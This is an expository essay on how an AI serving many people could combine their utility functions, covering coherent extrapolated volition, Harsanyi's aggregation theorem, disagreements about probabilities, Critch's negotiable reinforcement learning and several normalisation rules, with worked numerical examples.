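# Combining the utility functions of many people into one objective for an AI

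## The problem of one AI serving several people

An AI system that acts for more than one person needs a way to turn their separate wishes into a single decision. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, mentions everyday cases such as annotators who disagree about which of two answers from a language model is better, a recommender system with millions of users, and an assistant that plans a family's vacation. More speculative papers consider a machine so powerful that its decisions would affect everyone alive. Either way, the designers have to work out what each person wants and then decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

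Most work on the question represents a person's wishes by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The numbers are set so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number, meaning the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Machine-learning researchers often say "reward function" for much the same thing.

### Where the question arose

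Economists studied this problem first. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) recounts how, in the 1930s and 1940s, they rebuilt their subject on preferences alone, hoping to discard utility and its link to utilitarianism. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought numerical utility back almost at once as a tool for describing choice under uncertainty. In 1955 John Harsanyi used their version to argue that a planner who respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted average of individual utilities, a theorem that Pivato and Tchouante (2024) treat as the foundation of the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised a similar question about machines in 2004. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers were building methods that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024)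 traces from work by Ng and Russell in 2000 onwards. *EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues) points out that the leading companies align their language models to documents they write themselves, not to the preferences of the populations that use the models.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated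 wishes agree.

Where people disagree, the AI should mostly not interfere. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should stop them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Sometimes a helper has to choose, as when two people ask for different juices and there is only room to carry one kind. Arbital recommends bringing a juice that both like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second can tolerate, with something like a coin flip to decide whose preference wins.

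Yudkowsky measures agreement by the strength and clarity of preferences as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also asks for less consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Both rules presuppose a scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. He says that stronger emotions and more settled philosophy add weight, but warns that the essay describes what he wants, not how to do it. He meant the procedure only as a first step, which could then be rewritten according to humanity's extrapolated wishes, and he declared parts of the text obsolete within two days of writing it.

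### What a utility function measures

Suppose Ann prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to no ice cream. We cannot predict from that ranking alone whether she would choose vanilla for certain or a coin flip between chocolate and nothing. We also need to know how strongly she prefers each outcome to the next, which we learn from her choices between gambles.

We can measure Ann's utility for vanilla by setting her utility for nothing at 0 and for chocolate at 1. We offer her a choice between vanilla for certain and a lottery that yields chocolate with probability p and nothing otherwise, and adjust p until she doesn't care which she gets. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so vanilla's utility is also p. If she is indifferent at p = 0.625, the step from nothing to vanilla is 0.625 and the step from vanilla to chocolate is 0.375, or 60% as large. The wiki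 entry *utility function* uses the same proportions and states that such ratios of intervals are the only information the numbers contain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a short list of consistency axioms. One axiom is that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the general result that such a person has a utility function, and that it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This transformation multiplies every number by the same positive constant a and then adds a constant b. If a is 10 and b is 5, Ann's 0, 0.625 and 1 become 5, 11.25 and 15. Her choices don't change, because the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so whichever lottery had the higher expected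 value still does. The step from vanilla to chocolate is also still 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla.

The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. This doesn't matter when an AI serves only Ann. But if it also serves Ben, who has his own utility function, saying that "Ann's utility is higher than Ben's" has no meaning, because multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten would describe her equally well. Temperature scales also have arbitrary zeros and units, but anyone can find the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers in the same water. Two people's choices provide no such common reference for converting between their utilities.

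People's utilities can still be compared, but the comparison requires an assumption from outside the two utility functions. One such assumption is that happiness is what matters and that brain measurements can track it. Another is a designer's rule that everyone's best outcomes count equally, and so do everyone's worst.

Real people also fit the axioms imperfectly. Arbital describes a diner who picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions. No numbers can represent these choices, since onions would need a higher number than themselves. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that human psychology does not work by utility functions, and that modeling people with them is enough to guarantee some mismatch with their real decisions.

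### Ann, Ben and four plans

The table below lists two people's utilities for four plans. The last two columns give the total for each plan, first with the original utilities and then with Ann's multiplied by ten.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ann's utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann likes A best by far. She slightly prefers B to C, and the 0.1 means she would be as happy with B as with a lottery giving a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C. Ben likes B and C equally and has no use for A, and nobody has any use for D.

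If the AI adds the original numbers, it picks B. If it adds them after the rescaling, it picks A, although Ann's preferences haven't changed. A factor much smaller than ten has the same effect. If Ann's numbers are multiplied by k, plan A scores k and plan B scores 0.1k + 1, so A wins once k exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. The choice of unit is arbitrary, yet a 12% increase in Ann's numbers is enough to give Ann her favourite plan instead of Ben his. Some comparisons don't depend on the unit. For example, B beats C at any scale because Ann prefers B and Ben is indifferent between them.

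### Uncertainty about what people want

In the table, the AI knows what Ann and Ben want, but in practice it will usually have to guess. A hypothesis is one complete account of the world that the AI considers possible, including what each person wants. The prior mass of a hypothesis is the probability the AI gives it before seeing the evidence, and its posterior probability is the one the AI gives it afterward. A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it may meet. The plans in the table are simple examples of policies.

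*Maximal lotteries for value learning* gives a small example of all three. A woman sends a robot to buy her favourite fruit. The robot knows that she likes exactly one of apples, bananas and oranges, but not which one, so it has three hypotheses, each with a prior mass of 1/3. It can afford ten apples, ten bananas, ten oranges, or a basket with one of each. If her utility is the number of pieces she likes, ten of any one fruit has an expected utility of 10/3, and the basket has an expected utility of 1. The essay still recommends the basket, using a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which considers how often an option wins but not by how much. If the robot can phone her first, a better policy is to ask which fruit she likes and buy ten of it, which gives a utility of 10 for certain.

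Serving several people is a different problem from being uncertain about what one person wants. Suppose a robot is buying fruit for a woman and doesn't know whether she prefers apples, bananas or oranges. Only one of these preferences is really hers, and the robot can find out which by calling her. If it buys apples and she prefers bananas, it has made a mistake. An AI choosing a plan for Ann and Ben is serving two real people who will both live with the result, and no further evidence would justify leaving Ben out. If the AI picks plan A over the one Ben prefers, he has a complaint even though the AI may have made no mistake.

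A real system will face both uncertainty about what people want and disagreement among them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity, fully extrapolated, would agree on some proposition. The 99% expresses the AI's uncertainty about people's views, and the remaining 20% or so of humanity would disagree.

However, the problem with units arises in both cases. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that the problem of reaching agreement between agents reappears inside a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she is 99% sure of average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average well-being of the people in them, and 1% sure of total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, she can create one person at well-being 10 or a thousand people at well-being 1. The single person scores 10 on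 both theories. The thousand score 1 on the average view and 1,000 on the total view, for an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The thousand people get the higher expected score, even though she is only 1% sure of the theory that favors them, because that theory happens to use larger numbers.

### The general formula

Putting people and hypotheses together gives a formula that covers many of the proposals in this field. For each policy π, compute

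score(π) = Σₕ P(h) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Uᵢₕ(π)

and choose the policy with the highest score. Here h runs over the hypotheses and P(h) is the probability of each, prior or posterior depending on how much the AI has seen. The index i runs over the people, wᵢ is the weight of person i, and Uᵢₕ(π) is the expected utility of the policy for person i if hypothesis h is true, after normalisation, that is, after some rule has fixed one scale for each function so that the functions can be added. With one person in the sum, this is close to the proposal quoted in the wiki entry *value learning*: give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, attach a probability to each in the light of its interactions so far, and maximise the expected value over the pool.

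For example, the AI may be unsure about Ben's utilities. Under hypothesis h₁, the table is right. Under h₂, Ben cares only for plan A, so his utilities for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Ann's utilities are the same under both hypotheses, and each person has a weight of 1. Plan A then scores 1 under h₁ and 2 under h₂, while plan B scores 1.1 and 0.1. If h₂ has a prior probability of 10%, plan A's expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 and plan B's is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. The AI picks A, though it is 90% sure that Ben gets nothing from it. It would do so whenever the prior probability of h₂ is above 5%.

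Anyone using the formula first has to make three decisions. One is how to infer people's utilities. Yudkowsky wrote in a June 2004 mailing-list message that in the original mathematics of expected utility, what people want is deduced from what they decide. But people sometimes decide badly, and many different utility functions can fit a record of imperfect choices.

Another problem is how to scale the inferred utilities. The weights wᵢ don't settle this by themselves, because doubling Ann's weight has the same effect on the score as doubling her utilities. Giving everyone equal weights therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to normalise the utilities.

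Whether the AI should add people's utility functions at all is also disputed. The essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* calls normalising and adding them the most obvious recipe and defends it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against giving a highly capable AI any utility function, because some objectives are independent of one another and do not reduce to a common one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace aggregate preferences as the target with standards that the people affected negotiate for each AI system according to its role.

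Flipping a fair coin between plans A and B would give Ann an expected utility of 0.55 and Ben 0.5, for a total of 1.05. Many people would think this a decent way to treat them both. Plan B scores higher, at 1.1, even though it gives Ben everything he wants and Ann only 0.1. Any rule that adds expected utilities gives a coin flip the average of the two plans' scores, so it can never rank the flip above the higher-scoring plan.

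## Why the combined objective is a weighted sum

Adding utilities rules out ever preferring a coin flip to the better of its two results, which is a real drawback if fair chances matter. The main argument for adding them anyway is the theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi began by recalling that the economist Abram Bergson wanted to replace the sum with an arbitrary function that each person could choose to suit their own ethical views. He found that a few modest premises restrict the choice of function much more than Bergson's approach did.

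### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person has consistent preferences over lotteries, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and so has a utility function. He assumed the same of the group, or of the AI that acts for it, so the AI has a utility function W of its own. He then linked the two with an indifference premise: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI must be indifferent too. It follows that

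W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + a constant,

where the Us are the people's utility functions and the ws are fixed numbers.

The example of Ann, Ben and their four plans shows why. We can set the AI's utility W to 0 for plan D, which nobody wants, and write a and c for its utilities for plans A and C. A lottery that gives plan B or plan D with equal chances has an expected utility of 0.05 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. A second lottery, which gives A with a 5% chance, C with a 50% chance and D with a 45% chance, has the same expected utilities for them. Since Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the lotteries, the AI must be too. Its expected utility is W(B)/2 for the first lottery and 0.05a + 0.5c for the second, so W(B) = 0.1a + c. This is the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities for B, weighted by a and c, so choosing those two weights determines the AI's utility for B.

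The general proof works the same way. Each lottery gives a list of expected utilities, one per person. By the indifference premise, two lotteries with the same list have the same W, so W depends only on the list. If we mix two lotteries, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, every person's expected utility mixes in the same proportions, and so does W, because the AI also maximises expected utility. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property, so W must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

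The indifference premise alone would allow an AI to give Ann a negative weight and work against her. The Pareto condition, that the AI must prefer whatever everyone prefers, rules this out but still permits a weight of zero. To make every weight positive, we need a stronger version in which the AI also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects. Ann prefers A to D and Ben is indifferent between them, so the AI must prefer A, and Ann's weight must be above zero.

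*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* derives the indifference premise from the Pareto condition. Suppose Ann and Ben are both indifferent between X and Y, and both prefer plan B to plan D. If we add a small chance of B to X and an equally small chance of D to Y, they both prefer the modified X, and therefore so does the AI. This is true however small the chance is, so the AI can't prefer Y to X. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that it can't prefer X to Y either, so it must be indifferent.

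But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. As with rescaling, the AI prefers plan A to plan B exactly when Ann's weight exceeds 10/9 of Ben's. An AI that gives Ann twice Ben's weight and picks A meets all of Harsanyi's premises, and so does one that gives them equal weights and picks B. In the discussion below the essay, a reader raised the "utility monster", a person who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. The essay's author replied that the AI could multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. This is consistent with the theorem, but someone has to choose the coefficient, and rules for choosing it need assumptions beyond Harsanyi's premises.

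Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a weighted sum without assuming that the group has preferences of its own. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. Because the AI can randomise between policies, the points fill a region with no dents. Any Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. For Ann and Ben, the edge runs from plan A to plan B, and the line along it gives weights of 10 for Ann and 9 for Ben. Both plans, and every lottery between them, have a weighted sum of 10. The fair coin flip is therefore Pareto-optimal, and an AI using these weights could choose it, but would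 have no reason to choose it over A or B.

### Fair chances and the meaning of utility

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair coin toss can be better than either of its results. Suppose an AI has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Ben both need. Each has a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it, and their weights are equal. Giving the dose to Ann, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin to decide all score 1. Many people agree with Diamond that the toss is better, because it gives both a chance. An AI that preferred the toss would violate the premise that it has a utility function over lotteries.

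A commenter on the essay gives a version with higher stakes. One agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off than fighting would have to prefer a 50/50 lottery to certain paperclips or certain staples, and no utility function can represent that preference. Another commenter suggests tossing the coin first and then building an AI that maximises whichever utility function wins. Each agent gets a 50% chance, and the resulting AI is consistent. The original commenter replies that the agents chose the lottery themselves, and that the AI doesn't embody their joint preference for it.

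Harsanyi replied to Diamond that people who make decisions for society must follow the ordinary rules of rational choice. If the AI prefers the toss and the coin lands for Ann, it must now simply give her the dose, which it ranked below tossing a coin, so by its own ranking it should toss again. Diamond's defenders can answer that "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the dose outright". That makes the AI consistent. But if Ann and Ben care about having had a fair chance, their own utility functions already include it. If they don't, they are indifferent between the two outcomes, and an AI that isn't indifferent violates the premise linking its preferences to theirs.

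Rewarding equal results leads to a more obvious problem. Suppose an AI scores each result by adding Ann's and Ben's utilities and subtracting the gap between them. If it tosses a coin for the dose, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. A weaker medicine that they can share gives each 0.4 and scores 0.8. The AI chooses the weaker medicine, although Ann and Ben would both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.5. The essay uses this kind of case to argue against adding a separate term for equality.

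I'd put less weight on Diamond's original example than on cases where fairness has a price.

In the medicine example the options tie, so an AI that adds utilities can toss a coin to choose between them. With equal weights, though, a coin toss between plans A and B scores lower than plan B. Anyone who would still toss the coin has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise total welfare. We infer utilities from choices between gambles, so the numbers reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how much each outcome benefits them. Suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives Ann a welfare of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives each of them 36. The first has more total welfare, at 100 against 72. But its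 utilities add up to only 10, against 12 for the second, so an AI that weights the two people equally picks the second.

Harsanyi thought that satisfying preferences is what matters, and that the risks people will take for something show how much they want it. The essay agrees with him and argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already reflect. The dispute makes no difference to an AI whose job is to satisfy preferences, since it would choose the second outcome whatever we call the numbers. Designers who want the AI to promote welfare instead would need evidence about welfare that choices between gambles can't provide.

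The theorem also assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences. If the AI updated its objective as the population changed, people could gain by creating, destroying or modifying other people to shift the sum toward their own preferences.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. But people often disagree about what a plan will lead to, even when they want the same things. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory allows for this by giving each person subjective probabilities as well as a utility function. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asked whether a group could have its own probabilities and utility function and still satisfy the Pareto condition. He proved that if people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, the only rules that work are dictatorial, meaning that the group has to copy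 one person's probabilities or one person's utility function. Under the stronger version of the Pareto condition, no rule works.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, which is fatal. A man who thinks he will win with probability p has an expected utility of p − 5(1 − p) from fighting, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight.

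An AI that gives the two men equal weight will rank the duel below no duel whatever it believes about their chances, because the utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. Yet the Pareto condition requires it to prefer the duel, because both men do. It could do so only if it gave one man more than five times the other's weight and also shared that man's confidence that he would win, which would be close to taking his side completely.

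Mongin blames the Pareto condition in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). The duellists agree on what to do only because they disagree about both who is likely to win and who ought to win. He calls this spurious unanimity. In his own example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some welcome the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, while the others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge not to affect it. Mongin argues that an international organisation that would pay for the bridge shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it, because their reasons conflict.

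Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Harsanyi's indifference premise only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. This excludes the duel. They claim that the men's agreement is no reason for society to endorse the duel, but they don't claim that it should be forbidden. With this restriction, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utility functions, and the group's probabilities must be a weighted sum of individual probabilities. Further conditions are needed to guarantee that either set of weights is positive.

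Averaging probabilities can give absurd results when people have different information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer wants to know whether the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Say one ball in ten is white. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the total is even, because the other person would have to draw white too. Someone who draws a black ball puts the chance at 90%. If both people report 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

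*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) avoids this by separating the ethical question of how to weigh people from the factual question of what to believe. It uses events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. For example, people may disagree about whether tomorrow will be hot, but they will all give roughly a 10% chance to each possible value of the sixth decimal digit of the temperature. The agreement gets closer with each further digit. The paper applies the Pareto condition only to preferences about bets on such events, in the limit where the agreement becomes exact. The group's utility function must still be a weighted sum, but its beliefs are unconstrained. This suits an AI that knows more than the people it serves, because it can weigh their wishes without averaging their mistaken beliefs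 into its own.

In a 2022 draft, Pivato and Tchouante describe another approach, by Yves Sprumont, which keeps the full Pareto condition and accepts that the group will no longer maximise expected utility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the restricted conditions to people who hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

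Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the Pareto condition and lets the AI judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. They don't care what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

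If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so they both prefer this policy to an even split. A robot that adds their utilities with fixed weights after seeing the cake can't follow this policy. If Alice has between a third and two-thirds of the weight, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time.

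To get the better policy, the robot has to choose it before seeing the cake, by maximising

w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is the expectation according to Alice's beliefs and E₂ is the expectation according to Bob's. Alice's expectation includes her utility if the cake is red, multiplied by the 90% chance she gives to red. Bob's includes his utility if the cake is red, multiplied by only 10%. Once the robot sees a red cake, therefore, it acts as if Alice's weight were nine times Bob's. In general, each person's weight after some evidence is proportional to the starting weight multiplied by the probability that the person gave to that evidence. If the robot had to divide a series of cakes, and both people kept the same odds for each one, three red cakes in a row would leave Alice with 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times Bob's weight.

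If people share the same beliefs, they give the evidence the same probability, and the weights never change. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's formula as this special case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a later version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tested a simple agent based on it in a small simulated environment.

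The result doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the robot doesn't have one set of beliefs and a separate utility function. Critch shows that it behaves like an agent unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility function is the right one to maximise, and in the other, Bob's are. Evidence for Alice's beliefs is then also evidence that her utility function is the right one. Critch acknowledges that mixing facts and values like this is often considered an error, but a robot following any Pareto-optimal policy has to act as if it mixes them.

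Whether this is fair depends on what people knew and agreed to. Alice and Bob both want the bet, and each expects to do worse if a rule forbids it. But the bet produces no extra cake, and whatever the colour, their utilities add up to 30 instead of the 40 they would get from splitting the cake. The bet looks good to both of them only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would count a change as an improvement only if some shared belief could explain why everyone prefers it. The cake bet fails their test because it is worthwhile for Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one-third.

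Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough for fairness. He notes that a policy that serves only one player is also Pareto-optimal, and that people might misreport their beliefs to gain influence. His theorem also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob might change his mind if he knew what Alice had seen.

Shifting weights seem fair for two well-informed people who have compared their evidence and still want to bet, but they are much harder to defend as the default for an AI that serves a whole population. People with less education or worse information would tend to make worse predictions, and they would lose influence over every later decision, including ones unrelated to their mistakes. The essay on Harsanyi's theorem suggests applying the Pareto condition to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the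 AI does. Under that rule, the robot would tell Bob what it knew about the cake before letting him bet on its colour.

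## Putting utility functions on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights in the sum open. A normalisation settles them by giving each person's utilities a fixed scale. It takes some measure s of how far apart a person's utilities lie and divides them all by it:

Ûᵢ = Uᵢ / sᵢ

The AI then adds the divided utilities with equal weights. Some rules also shift each function, for example to put everyone's worst plan at 0, but this never changes the choice. If someone is indifferent between all the plans, s is zero, and the AI can leave that person out of the sum.

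The rules differ only in how they measure s. Ann's weight divided by Ben's equals Ben's s divided by Ann's. Of their four plans, plan A, Ann's favourite, wins if this ratio is above 10/9, and plan B wins if it is below.

### From the worst plan to the best

Range normalisation uses the distance between a person's best and worst plans:

s = max U − min U

Each person's best plan is then worth one unit more than their worst. Economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. Ann's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and B has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.

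In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. They mainly had to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's preference between two options may depend only on how each member ranks those two. But we can't learn whether Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Ben prefers B to A without comparing both options to something else. Any rule that responds to the strength of preferences therefore has to violate Arrow's condition.

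An example in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows why it is reasonable to break Arrow's condition. Suppose one person gives the beach a utility of 1 and the mountains 0, another gives the beach 0 and the mountains 1, and both give the lake the same number in between. Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking whether that number is 0.01 or 0.99, although the lake is almost worthless to both people in the first case and almost perfect for both in the second. The weaker condition lets us ignore only redundant options, which are those that everyone finds exactly as good as some remaining option or lottery. A second copy of plan A is redundant, but plan D isn't, even though nobody wants it, because no lottery over A, B and C gives both Ann and Ben a utility of 0.

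Dhillon's earlier solo derivation (1998) is less secure. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, disproved one of its theorems, and Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, call it an open question whether the derivation is correct. The counterexample doesn't affect the 1999 theorem.

Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one premise to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another by the equivalent increase in the probability of getting their best outcome rather than their worst. For Ann, getting B instead of C is as good as a 10-point increase in her chance of A. The added premise is that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares, the AI must be indifferent. In a weighted sum, those preferences cancel only if the two people have equal weights. Karni and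 Weymark acknowledge that comparing people in this way is an ethical judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. Someone who rejects the 0-to-1 scale has no reason to accept the premise.

Brandl extends the rule to people who disagree about probabilities. His main new axiom applies when a group is indifferent between two options and one member doesn't care about anything. If that member comes to prefer one of the options, and shares the group's beliefs about what each would lead to, the group must come to prefer it too. With five other axioms, this implies that the group should add range-normalised utilities and average its members' probabilities. Averaging probabilities runs into the problem that Mongin's urn illustrates.

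A more basic objection is that range normalisation uses only two points from each person's utility function, the best and the worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the theory that forbids lying, this would take her from the best value to the worst. Under the utilitarian theory, saving the four people in her family covers only about 4 parts in 20 billion of the range. Under range normalisation, she should therefore not lie, even if she gave the stricter theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

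If Ann sorts everything into acceptable and unacceptable, while Ben can imagine a few wonderful and terrible extremes, Ann will win most of their everyday disagreements. Ben's extremes matter less if the AI computes each person's range of utilities only over policies it could follow, since those policies may not produce such extremes, but a very powerful AI could produce many of them.

### Equal influence and variance

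Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from what they call the principle of equal say: two theories with equal probability, or two people with equal standing, should have equal influence on decisions. They argue that the best way to achieve this is to give every utility function the same variance, which means setting

s = √( Σ q(π) · (U(π) − Ū)² ),

where q(π) is the share of the total measure that goes to plan π, and Ū is the average utility, Σ q(π) · U(π). This s is the standard deviation. If we count the four plans equally, Ann's utilities have an average of 0.275 and a standard deviation of about 0.42, and Ben's have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is about 1.19, so plan A wins.

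One argument for the rule is geometric. We can treat Ann's four utilities as the coordinates of a point, (1, 0.1, 0, 0). A person whose four utilities were all equal would have no influence on the choice, so we can measure Ann's influence by her distance from the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. Each coordinate of that point is 0.275, and it is 0.84 away. Ben's nearest point has 0.5 for each coordinate and is 1 away. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 1.19 makes the distances equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of a person's utilities.

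This result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. The same argument leads to range normalisation if we measure distance by the largest gap in any one coordinate, and to a rule based on each plan's average distance from the median if we add up the gaps across all coordinates.

Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose the AI is choosing between two plans without knowing what other people want, and we give Ann a tiny amount of extra weight. The chance that this changes the decision is proportional to the gap between her normalised utilities for the two plans. So we could give everyone the same chance of changing a decision, averaged over all pairs of plans, by making everyone's average gap equal. This is a separate rule, mean absolute difference normalisation, which gives Ann and Ben a ratio of 1.29. But Ann also cares how much she gains when she changes a decision,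 and that gain equals the gap. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two plans drawn at random is twice the variance, so giving everyone the same variance gives them the same expected gain on average.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer normalising by variance because both arguments support it in the form they consider most natural. The voting argument assumes that the AI knows nothing in advance about which options the other people will favour. Under that assumption, normalising by variance equalises what people can expect to gain over many possible decisions, but not what they get from any one decision.

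### From an ordinary result to the best one

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, found another rule more appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he argues that an agent's job is to move the outcome from what a random policy would produce to the best it can achieve. The natural measure is then

s = max U − Ū.

Ann's best plan is 0.725 above her average and Ben's is 0.5 above his. The ratio of Ben's gap to Ann's is about 0.69, so B wins easily.

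This rule gives a rare dislike far more weight than a rare like. Suppose there are 400 plans and a person is content with all but one. His average is 399/400 of his maximum, so s is 1/400, and after normalisation the plan he dislikes is 400 units below the rest. Someone who likes exactly half of the plans has a gap of only 2 units, so the first person could block a plan that 199 people of the second kind want. If he instead wanted one plan and disliked the other 399, his gap would be only about 1 unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the rule for this reason. They also reject the reverse rule, which uses the distance from worst to average, because it has the opposite bias.

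Armstrong also came to doubt that a random policy was a good starting point, since it includes options that nobody would consider sensible. Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, replaces it with random dictatorship, in which the AI draws one person at random and does what that person likes best. With n people, and πⱼ* as person j's favourite policy, the measure for person i is

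sᵢ = Uᵢ(πᵢ*) − (1/n) · Σⱼ Uᵢ(πⱼ*).

Ann's favourite is A. Ben likes B and C equally, so suppose he names B. Random dictatorship then gives Ann an expected 0.55, which is 0.45 below her maximum, and gives Ben 0.5, which is 0.5 below his. The ratio is 0.5/0.45, or exactly 10/9, so A and B tie.

With two people, the favourites always tie, because each person's s is half of what they would lose if the other's favourite replaced their own. After normalisation, that loss is 2 units for both of them. A compromise can then win. Armstrong gives the case of n people who each have a different favourite, worth 1, and share a second choice worth 1/2. The second choice scores n/2 on the scale where each favourite scores 1, so it wins whenever there are more than two people, although random dictatorship would never choose it.

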